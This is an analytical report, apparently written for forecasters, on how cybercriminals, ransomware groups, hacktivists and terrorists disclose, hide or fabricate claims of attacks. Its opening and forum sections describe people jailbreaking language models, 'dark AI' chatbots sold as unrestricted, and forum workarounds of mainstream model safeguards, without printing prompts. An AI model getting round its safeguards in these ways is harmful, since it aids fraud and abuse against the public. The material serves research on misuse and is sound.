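The closest thing to an interview study of AI misuse is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to make language models produce output that the developers wanted to prevent, though most of them weren't misusing the models. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of such attacks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023 and lasted just under an hour on average. The participants included software engineers, academics, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm.

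Inie and colleagues found that people's main motives for attacking language models were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do. Popularity also came up. The researchers mostly avoided giving numbers for any motive, because they wanted to find out what motives exist, not how common each one is. Their study therefore shows forecasters that curiosity is a real reason to attack a model, but not how many attackers it accounts for.

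These people posted screenshots of successful attacks on Twitter and Reddit, and collections kept by a few prolific users became a resource for everyone, including the companies whose models were under attack. Participants were also careful about credit. One worried that the interviewers had overestimated his role, and stressed that most of the examples in his blog post were other people's work. Participants may have been more careful than hacktivists who claim attacks they had no part in because a false claim is riskier among people who know one another's work. But they were not open about everything. A participant who had talked about wanting to "subjugate" AI systems asked the interviewers not to attach his name to the remark.

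By their own account, none of the participants wanted to do harm or break the law, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview. The researchers also made open sharing part of their definition of the activity, which excluded anyone who found a way around a model's restrictions and kept it secret. The study therefore cannot show what proportion of people who attack models share their methods.

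The study is also dated, because its interviewees were playing with the first widely popular chatbots, and the worst result was often an offensive or absurd paragraph. A method that works on one of today's far more capable models is much more useful to a criminal, and publishing it could prompt the developer to fix the weakness. Someone acting out of curiosity might still publish, but a fraudster now has a stronger reason to keep quiet than in 2022.

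### From motive to disclosure

In the interviews and surveys, offenders' motives are only loosely related to how open they are. The Geost workers and Lapsus$ both gave money as their motive, yet the workers kept a low profile while Lapsus$ ran a public channel. Curiosity drove both the booter operator and the people who attacked language models, but only the latter made a point of publishing what they had done. The intended audience and whether the offender thinks he has anything to fear each seem to matter at least as much as motive.

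The way researchers find offenders also distorts the results. Suppose that 30 out of 100 offenders care mainly about status and 70 mainly about money. If the status-seekers have a 40 percent chance of being interviewed, because they talk openly, and the others have a 10 percent chance, the sample would contain on average 12 status-seekers and 7 people who want money. Status would then appear to be the main motive for 63 percent of offenders instead of 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but any study that starts with the most visible people is likely to err in the same direction. Samples from police files, like those used in research on criminal networks, leave out the offenders who escaped detection.

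Offenders also describe their motives after the fact, and they have reasons to shape what they say. A teenager talking to the police is better off citing curiosity than greed. Lapsus$ may have had the opposite incentive, since victims have more reason to think paying will work if a group says it only wants money. Where possible, forecasters should check what offenders say against what they did with the stolen data.

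The US think tank New America describes a youth cybercrime scene in which reputation still attracts newcomers, while AI and hacking tools sold by subscription have made it much easier to start. If that is right, AI may increase the number of status-seeking offenders more than it changes their motives.

### Operators who work for governments

Covert state actors are almost absent from this research because they do not give interviews. Outsiders learn about them mainly from indictments and leaks. In February 2024 someone published internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government clients, including chats in which employees complained about their pay. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The prosecutors alleged that I-Soon billed its clients between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each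 email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for an official buyer.

I-Soon could gain from disclosing its work, but only to officials who might hire it. Its staff sound more like the Geost workers than like Lapsus$. This evidence is also biased, because it favours contractors, who have disgruntled employees and sales records, over intelligence officers. Prosecutors also select facts that help to prove a crime, and these may not explain why anyone committed it. For such contractors, though, the individual hacker's motive may matter little to a forecast, because the client decides whether an operation becomes public, and an employee who boasts about it risks losing his job, or worse.

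## Posts and listings on criminal forums and extortion sites

Like the Geost chat logs, criminal forums record what offenders write to one another, but they contain only what members choose to post, and much of that is advertising. Leak sites are even more selective, because extortionists use them mainly to name victims who have not paid.

### How many forum users disclose crimes

Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, studied nulled.io, a forum with sections on topics from malicious tools to the game League of Legends. They used a leaked copy of its database, which covers January 2015 to May 2016 and includes private messages. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 label each of the 121,032 posts that opened a thread as benign, grey, crime-related or unclear. A benign post might ask about favourite films. A grey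 post, such as an offer to trade game accounts, could help with a crime without clearly breaking the law. Crime-related posts promoted, sold or asked for something illegal, including pirated software and malicious programs.

Four researchers labelled 100 posts by hand to check the model, which agreed with them 83 percent of the time. Its mistakes were usually one category off. With so few test posts, the true accuracy could be from about 75 to 90 percent.

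The model labelled 41 percent of opening posts grey, 30 percent benign and 26 percent crime-related. Crime-related threads also attracted the most replies, 58 on average against 12 for benign ones, although a few very popular threads pull up that average. Among the people who started threads, 37.5 percent wrote at least one crime-related opening post. But only about 11 percent of the nearly 300,000 people who posted on the forum ever started a thread, so the share of all posting users is much smaller:

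0.375 × 0.11 ≈ 0.04

About 4 percent, or some 12,000 people, disclosed something criminal in an opening post. They made up only 2 percent of the nearly 600,000 people who registered accounts in the same period.

Hoheisel and colleagues did not label comments or private messages, so the share of people who disclosed a crime anywhere on the forum is probably higher than they reported. Labelling errors may have inflated their figure, because every extra post gives the model another chance to wrongly count a harmless person as having disclosed a crime. If it labelled 5 percent of harmless posts as crime-related, a person who wrote ten of them would have about a 40 percent chance of being counted. Most people who started threads wrote only one or two, which limits this overcount. The broad definition of crime matters more to a forecaster, since someone who shared a cracked game in 2015 is a poor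 guide to who might misuse AI.

### Ambiguous posts and private messages

Hoheisel and colleagues also looked at how people's posts changed over time. They separated 30,242 occasional thread-starters from 2,885 very active ones and used a Markov chain to calculate how likely a post at one level was to follow a post at another in each group. A Markov chain assumes that the next post depends only on the current one.

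Occasional users most often began with a benign post and very active users with a grey one. Fewer than a third of each group began with a crime-related post. Users tended to stay at the same level, and when they moved, it was usually by one step, from benign to grey or from grey to crime-related. Hoheisel and colleagues interpret this as gradual escalation.

This pattern may partly reflect the fact that grey posts were the most common kind. A user whose posts were drawn at random from the overall mix would also go from benign to grey more often than from benign to crime-related. A model based only on the latest post also can't show whether anyone became steadily more open over months. It is plausible that users grow bolder as they settle in, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

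Grey posts were also the most closely linked to private messages. About 46 percent of thread-starters sent at least one private message. The researchers estimated how the odds of sending one changed with the number of posts a person had written at each level. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 46 percent chance means odds of 0.85. One step up the scale, roughly from no posts to two, multiplied the odds by 3.68 for grey posts, 2.64 for crime-related posts and 1.42 for benign posts.

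These figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If someone has a 46 percent chance of sending a private message, multiplying the odds by 3.68 gives odds of 3.13, or a 76 percent chance. That is about 1.65 times the original chance, not 3.68 times.

Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that some users write just enough to attract customers while keeping an innocent explanation available. The decision rule would predict this. Interested readers understand the hint, so an ambiguous post earns much of the credibility *r* of a plain one, with a smaller added risk Δq. But people who trade game accounts also need private messages, to exchange login details. Users who mostly wrote grey posts received 50 percent of the messages sent by mostly benign users, which is only slightly more than chance because they made up 46 percent of the message network. They sent 63 percent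 of their own messages to one another, a clearer departure from chance. These users may have been careful criminals or gamers doing business, but in either case a researcher reading public posts would not see their dealings.

### What forum members say about AI

The broadest study of AI on criminal forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words connected with AI, and kept 97,895 threads dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added data up to 10 July 2026.

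The researchers had a language model pick some of the threads they read, choosing those about AI-assisted coding. These threads were long, detailed and mostly relevant, but they gave a misleading picture because other uses of AI were far more common in random samples. A forecaster who collects striking examples of AI crime would be misled in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI. It saved time for people who could already program, while beginners still got more out of ready-made scripts. AI mattered most in businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites that earn ad revenue, networks of fake social media accounts and some romance scams. From January 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, but mostly for ordinary programming that legal businesses also need. Many announced a finished project and then complained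 that they couldn't make money from it.

Part of the explanation is that newcomers wanted company and a place in the community, which a chatbot doesn't offer, as much as they wanted technical knowledge. Reputation was also the second-largest topic, at 13.8 percent, in the collection of cybercrime texts that *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) analysed. Some members tried to build a reputation by posting long explanations written by chatbots, which irritated other members. When one user posted a tutorial on disguising malicious software with a chatbot's help, another replied that such methods would make a threat analyst's job easy.

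In 2026, members of the forums most concerned with programming looked for signs of AI-written code and treated its use as a betrayal of their craft. A hacker there could lose standing by admitting to using AI, which makes the value of attention, *a*, negative for that one detail. He might boast about a break-in but leave out that he used AI. Forum posts may therefore understate the role of AI even in crimes their authors want to publicize.

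Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, forum members would have been selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for open forums but weaker for people who profit most from keeping a method to themselves. As one forum member said of AI-generated influencers, the few who succeeded would never want attention.

Forum talk about a method can also decline for opposite reasons. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the method working well enough that nobody needed to discuss it. They interpret a similar decline in talk about criminal chatbots as disappointment. They could tell the two cases apart because they read the posts rather than only counting keywords.

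The study covers forums that anybody can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and people who communicate only in private. Some of the community may also have moved to Telegram or Discord. Members discussed using faked video to defraud companies mostly as something they had seen in the news, which suggests that more professional groups do it elsewhere. The study did not set out to cover governments. Its data end in July 2026, before the release of today's strongest models, so it is better evidence about the first three and a half years of chatbots than about the present.

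### Selling chatbots for crime

Sellers on these forums have advertised chatbots, sometimes called "dark AI", as free of safety restrictions and often as specially trained for crime. One advertisement from early 2023 promised anonymity and help with every kind of illegal hacking. The sellers have good reason to exaggerate, because buyers can't easily test the product before paying and can't go to court afterwards. Alarming press reports also give the sellers free publicity. Security companies benefit from the alarm too, because they sell protection.

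Even the number of products is misleading, because many of them share the same underlying service. Hughes and colleagues cite a study of 212 services that sold access to unrestricted chatbots, which found that all of them depended on just eight underlying services. In their own work, Hughes and colleagues saw few signs that anyone was using such products successfully. Most posts were requests for free access or speculation about the future, and people who had tried the tools said they couldn't produce working code without expert help.

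WormGPT, the best known of these chatbots, attracted heavy press coverage in 2023, and its maker withdrew it that summer. Hughes and colleagues quote a statement from the developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot, which they don't name. The statement closely matches WormGPT's closing announcement, although Hughes and colleagues date it to 2024. The developers complained that the media were damaging their reputation and described their product as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and the developers said people could get equal or better results by tricking ChatGPT itself.

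Publicity had once helped sell the tool, but now it brought the makers unwelcome attention and raised Δq. The product was also so easy to copy that a famous name was worth little. The makers' claim that the product was trivial is self-serving, since it would help them if they were prosecuted, but it is believable because critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion. Anyone relying on the sellers' words would have overestimated the tool while it was for sale and might have underestimated it after it closed.

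Forum members have talked less about such chatbots since early 2024 and have mostly turned to getting around the restrictions on mainstream models. From late 2024 they complained that their methods usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, whose restrictions don't change after release, but found them slower and less capable. Members also trade actively in accounts for the main chatbots and ask for help evading bans. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues noticed more scammers pretending to resell access to Claude.

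Prices may be more informative than descriptions, because a seller can easily lie about quality but can't keep charging more than customers will pay. In 2023 one seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nude images for $1 each, with discounts for larger orders. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, because effective safeguards should make the service more expensive.

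### How leak sites work

Ransomware groups use leak sites to pressure victims into paying. *What To Do Against Ransomware*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, describes how groups typically post a victim's name when negotiations fail and publish the stolen data after a delay. It cites earlier research which found that victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much when attackers had stolen data. The listing also warns future victims that the group carries out its threats, a reputation it needs as well as one for keeping its promises.

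Ransomware leak sites show only what criminals choose to advertise, according to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET. Still, they are one of the few sources that cover many countries and years. In *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, Müller and Yannikos (2026) combined data from two tracking services and counted 27,629 posts from 325 groups up to March 2026. The 15 most active groups made more than half of the posts.

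The extortion groups posted about half as much on weekend days as on weekdays, perhaps because they work a regular week or want to reach victims during office hours. Either way, the date of a post shows when a group announced an attack, not when it broke in. The United States accounted for 44 percent of the victims whose country Müller and Yannikos could identify, compared with 26 percent of world economic output. Attackers may prefer American companies. American companies may also be less willing to pay, which would put more of them on the sites even if attackers had no preference.

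The same problem affects attempts to measure the success of police action. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues examined 17 groups that had active leak pages when the authorities or security companies acted against them. Seven stopped, two took new names and eight carried on, typically listing fewer victims than before. Those eight may have attacked fewer companies, or attacked as many and listed fewer of them.

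### Victims who never appear

Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that, at least up to 2022, extortionists did not publicize most attacks on leak sites, although Müller and Yannikos think it reasonable to assume that they do. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) compared three lists of Dutch victims from 2019 to 2022: police reports, leak sites, and the records of a company that helps victims recover. It used capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, which estimates the total from how often the same case appears on more than one list.

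A simplified version of the estimate uses only two of the lists. The police knew of 48 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees. Leak sites listed 19 attacks, including ten of those 48. If the sites list the same share of all attacks, 10 in 48, then 19 listings imply about 91 attacks. This estimate is too low if some victims are more likely than others to appear on several lists. Meurs and colleagues allowed for such overlaps, added the third list, and estimated 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones.

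Meurs and colleagues' counts add up to roughly 356 attacks. Leak sites listed 40 of these, or 11 percent, and the police knew of about a third. Using the confidence intervals for the two company sizes, the leak sites' share ranges from about 9 to 13 percent. An alternative model that fitted the data nearly as well would lower it to 7 percent. A government survey of businesses also found more attacks than Meurs and colleagues did, although it may have included failed attempts. Their estimate for companies with 50 or fewer employees is too uncertain to use.

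Payment explains only part of the gap. The cybercrime news site The Record reported that 28 percent of 430 victims from the same years said they had paid. If leak sites had left out only those who paid, they would have listed about 72 percent of attacks. Leak sites also became common only in 2020, and some attackers lacked the resources to publish every case. Others may have listed prominent victims rather than small firms to improve their standing.

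Unlisted cases can also be the most expensive. JUMPSEC's *UK Ransomware Trends* (2024) mentions that a large pharmaceutical company paid $75 million to a group called Dark Angels, and that the payment went unnoticed for months. An average of harm calculated from listed victims would leave out cases like this.

Extortionists have used leak sites much more since 2022, so the share of attacks they list may well have risen. Recent figures for individual groups still suggest that many attacks go unlisted. The Gentlemen, one of the most active groups of 2026, had listed 412 victims by May, and Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) says that others probably paid and were never listed. An earlier investigation found more than 1,570 victims on a server that one of the group's partners used to control infected computers. Some of those victims may never have received a ransom demand,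 so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

Leaks from inside the groups could allow a better comparison. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes a stolen LockBit database with records of victims and negotiations, which researchers could check against the public list.

### Victims who were never attacked

Extortionists also list victims they haven't attacked. The group 0APT appeared on 28 January 2026 and posted more than 200 victims within about a week, according to GuidePoint Security (2026). By comparison, The Gentlemen took more than four months to list 332. After several reports cast doubt on 0APT's number, its site went offline on 8 February and returned the next day with 54 names (ZeroFox, 2026). According to Halcyon (2026), the files it offered for download were empty or contained random data, and several well-known organisations on the list said they had found no sign of a break-in.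 All three sources are security companies, which have more to gain from a frightening new group than from a fake one, so their doubts deserve some trust.

The false listings still did harm, prompting some of the named companies to begin emergency investigations (Intel 471, 2026). But 0APT may have meant them for other criminals. CyberScoop (2026) suggested that the group wanted to look successful enough to attract affiliates, the hackers who carry out attacks with a group's software in return for a share of the ransom. CybersecAsia reported that 0APT asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A group called Mogilevich had done much the same in 2024 before admitting that it had cheated other criminals out of about $85,000. Like customers choosing a criminal chatbot, affiliates choosing a group cannot easily check the seller's claims.

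0APT may have made a mistake by including other criminals among its supposed victims. When it claimed to have hacked two established ransomware groups, a newer rival called KryBit took over its leak site and revealed that 0APT had invented more than 190 victims, according to ThaiCERT's *Infighting in the Ransomware Scene* (2026). A false claim can thus provoke people who are better placed than the police to expose it.

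Recycled listings are harder to spot, because the stolen data may be genuine. Müller and Yannikos warn that some posts reuse old ones, but they don't estimate how many. They removed duplicates only when both the victim's name and the group's name matched, so a company listed by two groups counts twice. Counting it twice may be right if the company was attacked twice, but wrong if one group bought or copied the other's data.

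For a forecaster, the victims missing from listings usually matter more than the invented ones. Suppose a tracker lists 1,000 medium-sized and large companies and 5 percent of the listings are false. With the Dutch detection probability of 11 percent, the true number of attacks is 950 ÷ 0.11, or about 8,600. If 20 percent of the listings were false, the total would be about 7,300. With 5 percent false and a detection probability of 7 percent, as in the alternative Dutch model, it would be nearly 13,600. Invented victims matter more in counts of new or fast-growing groups, where a single false list like 0APT's can create a trend on its own.

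## Public claims of responsibility compared with what happened

The Dutch researchers could test extortionists' listings because many victims had also gone to the police. Claims by political groups are harder to test. Terrorism is the best place to start because bombings and shootings are difficult to hide, and the main database of terrorist attacks, which goes back to 1970, includes attacks that nobody claimed. Researchers can therefore count how often groups take credit for attacks.

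### Four ways to lie about an attack

Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014) point out in *Lying About Terrorism* that over half of terrorist attacks have no credible claim of responsibility. This is a problem for the common view that terrorists attack to send a message, because a government can't meet the demands of a group it can't identify. Kearns and colleagues argue that lying about an attack can also serve a group's aims, and describe four ways of doing it.

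A group can falsely claim responsibility. In March 2014, after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared, a group calling itself the Chinese Martyrs' Brigade emailed many reporters to say it was responsible. According to The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks*, observers immediately dismissed the message because it lacked detail and didn't fit the aims of the separatists who had supposedly sent it.

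In a false flag attack, a group commits violence and blames someone else. The best-documented examples come from governments. PolitiFact cites an operation Nazi Germany carried out in 1939 to justify starting World War II. Examples from terrorist groups are hard to identify because a successful false flag looks like an ordinary attack by whoever got the blame.

The "hot-potato problem" arises when a group blames a rival for an attack that the group did not commit. If a bomb kills shoppers and the public suspects two local groups, each has reason to accuse the other, whether or not it knows who planted the bomb. A group may also deny an attack without accusing anyone else, as the Taliban did in May 2013 after an attack on a Red Cross office in the Afghan city of Jalalabad. Abrahms and Conrad, who discuss the case in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016), believe that Taliban fighters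 carried out the attack against their leaders' orders.

The simplest way for a group to deceive the public about an attack is not to claim it. Abrahms and Conrad give the example of the gunmen who killed 160 people in Mumbai in 2008. Observers believe a known terrorist organisation sent them, but no such organisation took credit.

### How often groups take credit

American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks*, which summarizes work by Kearns and colleagues, reports that groups claimed 61 percent of attacks in the 1970s but only 14.5 percent from the late 1990s to 2004. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) reports that, in a newer database, between 8 and 13 percent of attacks were claimed each year from 2018 to 2022.

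Counting only claimed attacks would have been misleading. If there had been 1,000 attacks in a typical year of each period, claims would have fallen 76 percent, from 610 to 145, even though the number of attacks hadn't changed. Some of the actual decline in the share of attacks claimed may come from the databases, if researchers in later years recorded more of the small attacks that groups don't bother to claim.

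Claims rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. Small Wars Journal attributes this mainly to Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the fighting with Iran-backed groups that followed. The decision rule would predict such a rise, because a group already at war risks little extra punishment by claiming an attack.

Investigators often reach a view about who was responsible for an attack even when no one claims it. Kearns (2019), in *When to take credit for terrorism*, found that about half of the unclaimed attacks in 160 countries from 1998 to 2016 had been attributed to a specific group. At that rate, if groups claimed 12 of every 100 attacks, about 44 more would be attributed to a specific group and 44 would remain unattributed. The unattributed share could be larger for cyberattacks, and some of those attacks would also go undetected.

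### Which attacks groups claim

Abrahms and Conrad argue that groups leave some attacks unclaimed because of conflict between leaders and low-ranking fighters. Leaders tend to be more experienced, and many have learned that killing civilians reduces their popular support and provokes the government. Low-ranking fighters have less experience and fewer resources, so they attack easier targets, sometimes against orders. Leaders usually control what the group announces, so they can disown attacks they could not prevent.

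To test this, Abrahms and Conrad analysed up to nearly 28,000 attacks from the 1970s to 2011. Groups claimed 16.5 percent of attacks on military and government targets and 11.6 percent of attacks on civilians. That is a difference of only five percentage points, but it means groups were about 30 percent less likely to claim an attack on civilians, or 29 percent after controlling for the number of deaths, the type of attack and several other factors. Larger organisations, whose leaders have less control over their fighters, also claimed fewer attacks, though this fits equally well with the theory that small groups claim more to look strong.

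The Taliban claimed 42 percent of its attacks on military and government targets between 2001 and 2011 but only 27 percent of those on civilians. Rise to Peace's *The Flawed Narrative of Terrorist Attack Claims* (2017) found a similar slant in a small sample of attacks by the Somali group al-Shabaab. Security forces were the target of 39 percent of its attacks but 70 percent of those it claimed. A forecaster who relied on claims would therefore misjudge the mix of targets as well as the number of attacks.

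Other influences are less certain. Abrahms and Conrad found that competition between groups was an unreliable predictor of claims, while Kearns found that it made claims more likely. They also disagree about deadly attacks on civilians. Kearns found that a high death toll made a claim more likely, while Abrahms and Conrad found that it did not. The two studies cover different years and measure some things differently, so neither study is a safe basis for predicting what a particular group will do.

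The share of attacks that groups claim varies widely. According to Small Wars Journal, the Baloch Liberation Front, a separatist group in Pakistan, claimed 95 percent of its attacks, while al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula claimed 29 percent. These figures probably overstate how open the groups are, because a claimed attack automatically goes on a group's record, while an unclaimed one is added only if someone traces it to the group. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks and claims 20, and investigators link it to 30 of the others. Its recorded claim rate would be 20 out of 50, or 40 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. Hacker groups' records have the same bias.

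### False claims and how to check them

The data also give a rough lower limit of one in ten for the share of claims that were false. Abrahms and Conrad had information on rival claims for 665 attacks, and more than one group took credit for 74 of them. If each contested attack had two claimants, there were 739 claims in all, and at least 74 were false unless the groups had worked together. The share would be higher if some attacks had more than two claimants or if some undisputed claims were false.

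Contested claims were more common after attacks on military and government targets (15 percent) than after attacks on civilians (9 percent). This fits the idea that groups compete to claim the attacks that bring them the most credit, although the number of cases is small.

Groups can make their claims easier to believe by supplying something that only the attacker could have had. Just Security describes how Islamic State's attackers usually sent the group a pledge of allegiance beforehand, and ideally a video. After a truck attack killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the group released a video made by the attacker. Such evidence gave its claims a reputation for reliability. But in October 2017 it claimed responsibility for the mass shooting in Las Vegas, and investigators never found a link between the gunman and the group. A good record is a reason to take a group's claim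 seriously, but each new claim still has to be checked against the evidence.

### A water plant that did not exist

Claims of responsibility are harder to check for cyberattacks, because often only the attacker and the victim know what happened, and the victim may prefer to say nothing. A decoy solves this problem. The security company Forescout runs "honeypots", fake systems connected to the internet to watch intruders. One imitated the control system of a water treatment plant. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in, so Forescout could attribute any interference to intruders. It also knew there was no plant to damage.

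At 8:22 one morning in September 2025, an intruder used a default password to enter a decoy water utility. About seven hours later they logged in through a new account named BARLATI. By 11:19 the next morning they had put an obscene message bearing that name on the login page, disconnected the control screen from the equipment it appeared to monitor, changed the equipment's settings, and switched off logs and alarms. TwoNet, a pro-Russian group, then claimed on Telegram that it had disrupted a Dutch water facility, according to The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers caught bragging about attack on fake water utility*.

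TwoNet's announcement was partly true. Someone had broken in and changed settings, but the facility and the disruption were imaginary. If the victim had been a real utility that denied everything, outsiders would have had to choose between two accounts, each from a party with a stake in the matter. A reporter who learned only that no water supplier had suffered an outage might have concluded that TwoNet had made up the whole story, as some extortionists make up their listings.

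The case also shows that a false claim of harm can be good evidence of intent. The industrial security consultant Dale Peterson (2025) infers from the boasting that the group thought the plant was real. If so, the group was willing to tamper with a town's water supply and switch off the alarms that would have warned the operators.

The incident is weaker evidence of what TwoNet can do. The password was a default, the intruder's first attempts to read the database failed, and the intruder never tried to take over the underlying computer. Failing to notice the decoy looks like another sign of inexperience, but Peterson points out that outsiders don't know how realistic it was. He also notes that the attribution to TwoNet depends on the group's own messages. Forescout associates the alias used in the decoy with the group, which makes it less likely that TwoNet simply claimed someone else's intrusion.

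The intruder signed the login page but switched off the logs. This fits the usual wish for credit under a nickname, although switching off the logs could also have been more vandalism.

TwoNet had reasons to advertise. It had opened a new Telegram channel on 14 September after losing its earlier one, and its posts offered ransomware for $830 plus half of each ransom, hacking for hire, and access to control systems in Poland. *Time is of the Essence* argues that the value of claiming an attack changes as a terrorist group ages. The same may be true of hacker groups, since a new one with something to sell has no other record to show customers. By the end of September, TwoNet had announced its closure.

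One honeypot is not enough to estimate what share of hacktivist claims are false. If a researcher checks one claim and finds it false, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 3 to 100 percent. Checking 100 randomly chosen claims would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate. Forescout said TwoNet's was the first public claim it had been able to match to one of its honeypots, so a sample of that size could take a very long time to collect.

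More decoys would still leave gaps, because hackers who claim an attack without breaking into anything never touch a decoy, and skilled intruders may recognise one and leave. Decoys therefore mostly catch groups that broke into an easy target.

The same decoy also recorded attacks that nobody claimed. In February 2025, someone using internet addresses in Iran spent several days probing the decoy's controllers and tried to change their settings. In early March, intruders using a hosting company with reported links to Russian cyberattacks spent more than four hours altering its settings and alarms. Forescout says that attacks like these rarely appear on Telegram. It gives examples rather than a full count, so we can't calculate what share of attacks are claimed, but the examples suggest that the group that boasted was the exception.

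### Exaggeration by hacktivists

In a joint advisory, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners examined four pro-Russian groups that break into industrial equipment: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, NoName057(16), Z-Pentest and Sector16. They concluded that the groups mainly want notoriety and regularly make false or exaggerated claims about their attacks to get more attention.

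Some of the errors may be honest. The groups look for any equipment they can get into and often work out whose it is only afterwards, so they frequently name the wrong victim. They also tend not to understand the processes they interfere with, so a group may claim to have shut down a screen that the operators switched off themselves while responding to the attack.

The desire for attention also affects what they attack. Z-Pentest largely avoids the usual hacktivist method of flooding websites with traffic and instead claims intrusions into industrial equipment. The agencies see this as an attempt to win more media coverage. A rise in such claims could mean that more hackers have learned to attack infrastructure, or only that reporters have lost interest in brief website outages.

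The agencies say that some attacks by these groups have caused physical damage, though not injuries. Most often, operators temporarily lose the ability to monitor their equipment and have to run it by hand.

The table compares five public claims with what others found. *2026 State of Security* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, covers the claims about India and Cambodia, both from conflicts in 2025.

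| Public claim | What others found |
|---|---|
| TwoNet disrupted a Dutch water facility | The break-in was real, but the facility was a decoy |
| A hacker linked to TwoNet controlled over 1,000 cameras and the heating at an Italian regional council | Leaked files pointed to poorly protected cameras. The alleged victim said they were not in government buildings and denied the claim about heating |
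| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made water tanks in Texas overflow | The tanks lost tens of thousands of gallons |
| Hackers brought down 70 percent of India's power grid | Indian officials reported many attacks but no effect on the electricity supply |
| The pro-Thai group KH Nightmare stole hundreds of gigabytes from Cambodia's government | Many of the files were repackaged or partly fabricated |

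Four of the five claims had some truth to them, and the Texas claim was accurate about the main effect. But people tend to investigate claims that are important or suspicious, so these cases do not show how reliable hacktivists' claims usually are. The claim about India came from Pakistani social media accounts rather than from the hackers, and supporters can exaggerate an attack even when the attackers are careful about what they claim.

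Forecasters should probably record separately whether the intrusion happened, who the victim was and how much harm it did, because a hacktivist may be right about the first and wrong about the other two. If they recorded TwoNet's whole claim as true or false, they would either count a water outage that never happened or leave out a real intrusion.

### Governments that claim attacks through fronts

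The agencies believe that two of the groups in the advisory have ties to the Russian state. They believe that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, probably supported the creation of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn in early 2022, and that people suspected of belonging to the service paid for the group's attack tools until at least September 2024. They also believe that an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin created NoName057(16) as a covert project. The organisation's staff built the group's attack software, paid for its infrastructure and chose targets. If the agencies are right, the group that claimed the freezer attacks in November 2026 is a state front.

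Even so, the government may not approve every post. The agencies say that the administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn became dissatisfied with the GRU's support and helped found Z-Pentest, separately from the GRU, in September 2024. A front's staff may have their own reasons for seeking attention, and may keep their habits and followers after the sponsorship ends.

Governments can use front groups to claim attacks that Poznansky and Perkoski would expect them to keep quiet about. Recorded Future adds that these groups also make a government's cause look popular at low cost, because they appear to be spontaneous volunteers.

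Iran has used fronts for years. CyberAv3ngers, a front that American agencies link to the Shahid Kaveh unit, made exaggerated claims early on, according to Forescout. American officials later accused people allegedly connected with it of using malware designed to compromise industrial control systems. Anyone who dismissed the group because of those claims would have underestimated it. Forescout expects the same pattern in other groups that move from attacking websites to attacking equipment.

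A front group's claim can also make a government's later announcement easier to believe. A hacktivist group claimed in 2024 to have stolen thousands of documents from Israeli nuclear facilities, and in 2025 Iranian state media and then Iran's intelligence services made similar claims. A forecaster who counts the hacktivists and the government as independent sources may think the claim is better supported than it is.

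Israel may use the same method. Predatory Sparrow, a group that attacked Iran's financial sector during the June 2025 war between the two countries, is widely suspected of working for the Israeli government, though there is no definitive proof.

If France is right to blame the Shahid Kaveh unit for the freezer attacks of October 2026, the attacks show that a unit can speak publicly through a front persona and still not claim a later attack, leaving investigators to work out who was responsible.

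Terrorism data also give little support to the idea that state-sponsored groups stay silent about their attacks. According to Small Wars Journal, sponsors often press groups to keep quiet so the sponsors can deny involvement. Yet groups backed by Iran claimed 37 percent of their attacks between 2021 and 2024, a larger share than jihadist or ethnonationalist groups did. Much of that figure comes from the war that began in October 2023, so it may not apply in peacetime. After controlling for other factors, Abrahms and Conrad found that state sponsorship had no consistent effect on whether groups claimed attacks.

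A sponsor's wishes may affect whether a group claims some attacks more than others. The National Interest reported that Hezbollah, which Iran supports, had claimed about half of 92 attacks between 1998 and March 2014. Hezbollah tended to claim attacks on the Israeli army, which pleased its supporters, but stayed silent about attacks in Bahrain in 2012 that would have angered some of its government sponsors. A forecaster studying state-backed hackers might also do better to estimate a separate claim rate for each kind of target than one rate for the whole group.

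### Checking whether an attacker used AI

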